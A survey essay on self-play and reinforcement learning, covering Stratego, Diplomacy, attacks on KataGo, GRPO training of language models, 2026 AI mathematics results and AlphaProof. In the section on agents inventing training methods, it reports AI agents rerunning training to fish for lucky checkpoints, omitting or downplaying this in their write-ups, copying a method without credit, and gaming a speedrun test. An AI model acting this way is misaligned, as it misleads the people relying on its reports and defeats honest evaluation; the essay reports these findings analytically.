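*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to achieve a superhuman result in Stratego. Ataraxos learned from scratch by self-play, for a few thousand dollars. To keep the policy from cycling, its developers used regularisation, a penalty that restrains how far the policy can move toward whatever currently looks best. They combined a strong penalty with large updates early in training, then reduced both. A separate network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos samples several possible arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays out candidate moves under each, and adjusts its policy before choosing a move.

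Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. The series lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Large amounts of hidden information no longer prevent self-play from reaching a superhuman level, at least in a two-player game with a fast simulator.

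### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This is true of every equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

In games with more than two players, or with shared interests, it can matter a great deal which equilibrium an agent learns. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has perfected one will do badly in a country that uses the other. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that agents that learned to talk only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with unlimited computing power.

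Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Only one can win outright, but players need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. They also tested it in the full seven-player game against SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. They trained a second DORA from a different random start, and another agent whose networks were first trained on human games. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another, so an equally good player would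 score one seventh (14.3%).

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA plays very well among copies of itself but badly among other players. Even agents from separate runs of the same algorithm do badly with each other, which suggests that each run learned its own conventions. The agent whose training began from human games became much stronger than SearchBot when playing among copies of SearchBot, but it did very badly among copies of DORA.

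A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues built Diplodocus, which stays close to human play throughout training. Each player in its self-play games maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward from policy π, τ is a policy trained to imitate humans, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. A larger λ makes play more like the human examples and less focused on reward. Diplodocus models its opponents with a range of λ values but uses a low one to choose its own moves, so it predicts roughly human behaviour from others without copying human mistakes.

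Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its advantage over DORA is clear. Starting from human data was not enough by itself. In a separate test among programs, an agent that started from human play but had no penalty for drifting away from it scored 15%, compared with 28–29% for Diplodocus.

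AlphaStar needed human data to find good strategies in StarCraft, whereas a Diplomacy agent needs it to learn which of many workable conventions people use. More self-play can't supply that information. An agent could presumably learn these conventions by playing with people, which is also learning from experience, but it would need far more such games than any tournament provides.

Some games with more than two players are less demanding. Six-player poker, for example, gives players little reason to cooperate, and self-play has worked there even though nothing guaranteed that it would.

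### The attacks on KataGo

Go meets all the conditions of the two-player guarantee, and its leading programs are far stronger than any human in normal play. But the guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium, and training on a game as large as Go only approximates one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how much this matters by training programs to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns with a version of the AlphaZero loop.

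The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, both in training and during play, but had no access to the network's weights. It learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A simple restriction on passing stopped this, so Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the restricted version. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

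This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million simulations, which can take more than an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

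People can repeat the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

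KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from cyclic positions. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the patched version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this patch and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

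| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

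Different attackers produced these figures, so the rows are not a strict ranking. The 91% result came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The others were variations on the cyclic attack that look similar to a human. People could carry out several of the new attacks themselves.

The defences did stop the attacks that KataGo had trained on, and they made new attacks require more computing, as *Beyond the Board* (2024) also reports. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine-round defence won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect KataGo from new ones, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method for finding weaknesses with less computing, called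 MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent fails and doesn't need to train an attacker.

### What "superhuman" means for such a program

KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin in its average results against the opponents it normally meets, which is what ratings and championship matches measure. The attacks show that its worst-case strength, meaning its average result against the possible opponent it does worst against, is very poor. DORA has a similar gap in two-player Diplomacy, where it beat top humans but lost 90.5% of games to a program trained to exploit it.

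Nobody plays Go perfectly, so every player has some weakness. A human champion might also lose to strange strategies if an attacker could practise against them millions of times without the champion learning from the games. But human amateurs can easily learn to avoid KataGo's mistake. A champion who lost this way would start to adapt after a few games, whereas KataGo's weights stay fixed until its developers retrain it.

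The attacks also weaken the assumption that an agent's data improves as its results do. KataGo's self-play data got harder as it improved, but only in the kinds of positions that its copies tended to reach. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing an opponent with identical reasoning discourages exploration, and that this left KataGo with a faulty way of judging whether a group of stones is safe. Their experiment with a transformer makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause, but it can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

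AlphaStar's exploiters tried to find such weaknesses during training, and similar methods might make Go programs more robust. The main evidence so far that Ataraxos has no such weakness is that Niemeijer found no reliable way to beat it in 20 games. But Go players had been using KataGo for about three years before a program trained to attack it exposed the cyclic weakness.

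## Reinforcement learning on language models: does it add new abilities?

AlphaGo Master started from human data and then became superhuman at Go through RL. Language models also start from human data and improve through RL, but their RL stage has usually been short compared with pre-training, and it learns from answers the model can already write. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If RL only improves reliability, human text still limits what the model can do, and Silver and Sutton's argument loses much of its support outside games.

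### How the training works

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares that answer with the known one. The usual reward, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it, is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the check is typically a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs.

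The language model is the policy, each action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward comes only at the end, perhaps after thousands of tokens. AlphaZero handled late rewards with a value function, but for a language model a value function often means training a second very large network. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the second network by comparing each answer with other answers to the same problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto standard algorithm for RLVR.

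One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The program checks each answer and gives it a reward R.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

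Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
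|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct answer that includes a pointless detour has the detour reinforced too. This mostly averages out over many answers, because pointless detours turn up in wrong answers as well. To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, GRPO also limits each update. For each token it maximises

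min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, if a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not increase the objective any further. The original version of GRPO also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, much as Diplodocus's training kept it close to human play.

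GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search could find a good move that the network had ranked last. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a correct one about 8% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, fewer than one group in a thousand does. The problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore give no signal, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out.

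### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training famous in January 2025 with its report *DeepSeek-R1*. To build R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual first step of fine-tuning on worked solutions. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning, partly because it expected the model to learn to exploit the grader.

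On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and it increasingly went back to check its own work, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar self-checking in answers from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any RL.

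R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, on a small set of readable examples before applying RL. DeepSeek also found that a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, improved more by imitating answers written by R1, a technique called distillation, than through RL on its own answers. It scored 72.6% on the AIME after distillation and 47.0% after RL.

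R1-Zero's results show that RL can make a model far better at solving a problem in one try, but they don't measure how many of the same problems the base model would have solved given hundreds of tries.

### Giving the base model more tries

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

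pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a test is the average over all its problems. A 1% chance per try gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. A model can therefore look hopeless at a problem in ordinary use and still solve it in most large samples.

Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. After RL, it might solve the easy one 90% of the time and never solve the hard one.

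| Tries (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is about three times as good as the base model with one try, but the base model overtakes it at eight tries. People who ask a chatbot a single question will therefore prefer the trained model, though the base model might work better for someone with plenty of computing power and a reliable automatic checker to pick out the one good answer.

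Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Their 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results, whereas distillation from a stronger model did let a model solve new problems.

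With enough tries, a model could get some AIME questions right by luck. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given question right at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning on the hardest questions, and usually found at least one answer with valid reasoning. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because random code almost never passes a good set of unit tests.

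### Longer training and the disputes of 2026

A better objection is that the RL runs were too short and their problems too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. They periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty for moving away from the reference model wouldn't stop progress.

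On some tasks, the starting model failed however many answers it sampled, but the trained model did well. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, especially on logic puzzles. On some mathematics problems where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as it had for Yue and colleagues. The results of both papers are compatible with RL adding little in areas that pre-training covers well and more in areas it covers badly.

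But ProRL started with a model that had already been trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, rather than with a true base model, so some of its ability came from DeepSeek-R1's own RL training. The model was also very small, and a larger base model might be able to solve the same puzzles without any RL.

Three papers from 2026 examine why coverage shrinks and what might extend it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* sorts problems by how well the base model did on them before training. Problems the base model never solves have little coverage to lose. Losing coverage matters most on problems it rarely solves, where extra tries would have helped. The paper proposes a training method to protect this coverage but does not claim that the method finds kinds of solution the base model lacked.

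*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains the loss mathematically. It treats a model as choosing from one set of strategies for all problems, and RL as raising the probability of the strategies that earn more reward. Suppose algebra solves the easy problem in the table above and only a diagram solves the hard one. If the model starts more of its answers with algebra, it has to start fewer with a diagram. The paper proves that once strategies are specialised in this way, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on some problem. If that chance falls on the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained one at some k.

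This is a good explanation of how RL can make a language model narrower. It can't show that RL never creates a strategy, because the proof assumes that RL only multiplies the probabilities that strategies already have, so a strategy with a probability of zero stays at zero. A network that learns to combine two techniques in a new way doesn't obviously fit this assumption.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is more optimistic. It proposes a sensible test, which is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of tries. To provide the missing signal on hard problems, it suggests training on easier ones first. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries learns almost nothing from it. If practice on easier problems raises that to one in 20, about a third of its groups of eight tries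 will contain a correct answer, which gives GRPO a signal to train on.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so a base model would write any proof if it could try for long enough. In practice, saying that a base model "could not solve" a problem means that it did not solve it in a few hundred or a few thousand tries. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played a perfect game by luck, but people don't conclude that RL merely made it more reliable at Go.

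Some arithmetic suggests how much a model can gain from reliability alone. Suppose a problem takes several steps, all of which must be right, and the model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. Suppose also that RL on short problems raises that chance from 50% to 90%.

| Steps | Base model, one try | After RL, one try | Base model, 256 tries | After RL, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
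| 2 | 25% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 22% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | practically 0% | 73% |

On two-step problems, pass@256 shows no difference between the models, so a researcher might conclude that RL added nothing, but only the trained model has a realistic chance of solving 50-step problems. Real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent, and a model that is reliable on short problems may still fail on long ones. Still, this suggests that pass@k on short competition problems may be a poor guide to performance on long proofs or large programs.

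*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* defends a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. It uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's theory that knowledge grows through blind variation and selective retention, as in biological evolution. The paper argues that RLVR is a genuine selection process, because it generates varied answers and keeps those that pass the check, and that it can therefore produce new knowledge. Like RLVR, natural selection acts only on variants that have already appeared, yet over many generations it produces organs that no ancestor had. The analogy depends on many rounds of selection, each building on the last, so it fits prolonged training better than the short runs that Yue and colleagues studied.

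### Open problems in 2026

Testing models on problems that no human has solved avoids one difficulty with ordinary tests, because the solutions can't be in the training data. In 2026, language models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces these results from May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems.

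**The Riemann hypothesis.** On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

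By the evening of the release, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that independently written checkers accepted the proof. A computer check is only useful if it checks the right theorem, so *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how two separate tools were used to compare what Alpöge had proved with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. The two statements matched, and the communities certified the proof as correct the next day.

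In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them already new, and steered the work to the right analogous situation. From there, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me". For example, one step uses a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations from number theory, and Alpöge thought the length of the chain Claude suggested would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested using √X lifts, which is a thousand when X is a million.

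The proof also built on recent work. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. The timeline in the announcement starts on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16 with the proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the AI of the time could not have proved the hypothesis alone. An earlier attempt gives his claim some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to prove the hypothesis and had failed, although it found a related result. The comparison is loose because the model, the effort and the available mathematics may all have changed by November. Measuring how much Alpöge's guidance contributed would require running the same model without it.

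Mathematicians also can't yet tell whether the proof mostly combines known techniques in a new way or introduces new ones, because they haven't extracted its main ideas. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. (The figure of 250,000 pages in the announcement was a joke.)

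The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI published a refutation by its AI on October 26, with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. So extensive human guidance is not always necessary, even for a central problem in the theory of computing.

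On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model got little human guidance, mostly a single prompt per problem, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

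If each family corresponds to about one problem, the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. These were research problems, so that rate is more impressive than the same score on a school exam. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Other mathematicians still have to work out which of the results matter.

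### How much of this is due to RL?

These results show that AI systems first trained on human text can discover things that no human knew, but they don't show that RL was responsible. The models had learned from an enormous amount of mathematics, probably had a great deal of RL, and used a lot of computing while working on each problem. The accounts of the three results describe the mathematics and the checking in detail, but not how much each stage of training contributed.

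A laboratory could separate these contributions by giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same problems, tools and computing budget, then comparing how many proofs from each passed the checker. This would be a pass@k test with long proofs instead of competition answers. The arithmetic above suggests that the base model would do very badly, because a long proof has so many steps to get right. That result would be strong evidence for RL, but so far it is only a prediction.

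Mathematics is also unusually well suited to RL, which makes other kinds of research a harder test. A proof checker can establish with little computation whether a proof is valid, so the same tool can supply rewards in training, as it did for AlphaProof, and pick out successes afterwards.

### Can AI agents invent training methods?

Results in machine-learning research are measurable, but they are noisy and slow to obtain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch asked two AI agents, based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for training language models after pre-training. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO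 paper. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. After similar amounts of training time, the part of Sol's method that Epoch counted as legitimate achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even this seemed to come from copying earlier methods.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Such tricks work when the score is noisy and nobody reads the logs, but they would not have worked with a proof checker.

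Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. So the agents struggled to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. But this was a single task, and Epoch compared the agents with a paper it had chosen for its success, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too.

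In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of smaller experiments. They gave six agents six machine-learning tasks, such as identifying bird species in photographs and forecasting time series. Each agent did every task with and without a set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. In each, the agent had up to 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten solutions.

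Ten configurations matched or beat the best published human result. Eight of them did so on the same task, classifying the emotions expressed in short texts. On three of the six tasks, no agent matched the best human result. All ten configurations used ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models and are a well-known way to raise a score.

Yang and colleagues also measured how original the agents' methods were. For each task, they broke the human methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each. They then counted the modules in which an agent's method differed from the closest human one.

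| Difference from the closest human method | Share of agents' methods |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3% |
| One module | 28.4% |
| Two or more modules, or outside the framework | 26.3% |

Only 3.2% of the methods didn't fit the framework at all, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. A typical agent also tried only three or four distinct designs in up to ten attempts. Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of 60 configurations. Giving agents human-written papers made no consistent difference, perhaps because they opened only 5.4% of them.

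This looks like the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw, in which a model returns to a few strategies that usually work. But the study can't show whether RL caused it, because it had no base models for comparison. It also lacks a human baseline for originality, because the framework came from the human methods, which therefore fit it automatically. Testing whether 3.2% is low would require building the framework from older papers and checking how many newer human methods fell outside it. Much human research in machine learning also changes one module at a time.

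The hardware was also modest, and larger budgets have had mixed results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a November benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges, in which agents had 12 hours and more powerful GPUs. All five models tested fell below the target. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the human record on a narrower task, cutting the best time for training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy by 7.6%, though it also gamed the test. That task has a fixed goal, quick runs and a single number to improve, so it is much more like a game than inventing a new training method is.

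## Agents that make their own problems and goals

Self-play provides an opponent at the right level, but most work has no opponent. A theorem to prove or a software bug to find doesn't get harder as the agent gets better. An agent that learns from such work needs problems at the right level, and has to find or make new ones once it has mastered the old ones.

Go also has a single starting position from which self-play can reach all the others. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, mathematics has no equivalent. A program that learns to prove theorems therefore needs a large and varied collection of statements to start from.

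### Why medium difficulty teaches most

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, and it learns more from some mixed groups than from others. If k of n answers are correct, the absolute values of their advantages add up to 2√(k(n − k)). For a group of eight, that is 5.3 with one correct answer and 8 with four. The table averages this total over the groups a model would produce at a given solve rate, its chance of solving the problem on one try.

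| Solve rate | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | Average total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 57% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 99% | 7.4 |
| 90% | 57% | 3.4 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.4 |

By this measure, a problem that the model solves half the time provides about 18 times as much training signal as one it solves 1% of the time. The measure doesn't account for whether a problem is worth learning from, so a yes-or-no question that the model can only guess at also scores highly, because the model gets it right half the time.

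### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to write proofs in Lean. An episode starts with a statement to prove. The agent is given what it may assume and what it still has to show, and it chooses a "tactic", a short command that carries out one step of the proof. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the updated assumptions and goals. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better.

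Some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof scores such a position by the part that needs the most steps. If one part needs three more steps and another needs ten, the score is −10, not −13. The search also concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because finishing the easy part is useless if the hard one can't be proved. Otherwise the search resembles AlphaZero's, with a network that suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The network, which has 3 billion parameters, learned first from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs.

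Google DeepMind (2024) named limited training data as one reason AI systems still struggled with general mathematics. People had written few problems in Lean, so AlphaProof's developers trained a version of their Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

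Many of the translations were wrong. In a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator succeeded on its first try with only 60%. But a bad translation is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof can practise by trying to prove or disprove it. For example, if the translator leaves out the word "positive" from a claim about positive integers, the new claim may be false, and AlphaProof can practise by disproving it.

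A scheduling program decides which statements AlphaProof attempts. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof has solved in some recent attempts but not others. It gives low priority to statements that AlphaProof always proves or never settles, though a statement's search budget grows with repeated failures, up to a limit. When the search finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, its steps become training data, while failed attempts are discarded. The main RL run took about 80,000 TPU-days (days of work by a single TPU), and translating the problems took about 100,000.

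When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can practise on variants of it. Gemini writes these variants, which include special cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help. It then writes more based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem, using the same RL loop as before. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time RL, and measured how much it helps on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

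| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved (no geometry) | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, ten times as much test-time RL raised the share solved by only another 4.4 percentage points. The agent solved more than 70% of the algebra and number theory problems but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

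At the 2024 IMO, human experts translated the new problems into Lean. For questions that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved many of the wrong ones before attempting full proofs. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. But each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems. Later systems have gone much further, leading to the research results of 2026.

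AlphaProof is strong evidence that an agent can keep learning from program-generated problems if something reliable checks the answers. It still depended on a million problems written by people. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics requires inventing new ones.

### Models that write their own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does without human-written problems by using one language model both to propose exercises and to solve them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing. Given a program that sorts a list, it might have to predict the output for 3, 1, 2, or find an input that produces 1, 2, 3. It might also have to write a program from a short description and a few examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code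 to establish the right answer. The only example the developers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if all of them succeed or all fail. This seems to favour exercises that are almost impossible. In practice it doesn't, because the solver gets only a limited number of tries. If its true chance of success is p and it gets eight tries, the proposer can expect

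(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term is the chance that all eight tries fail, in which case the proposer gets nothing. The expression is largest when p is about 26%, so the proposer does best with exercises the solver gets right roughly one time in four.

In a second system, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a "Challenger" writes mathematics questions in words and a "Solver" answers each one ten times. There is no program to run, so the Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one, so the reward is highest when half the answers match. The Solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

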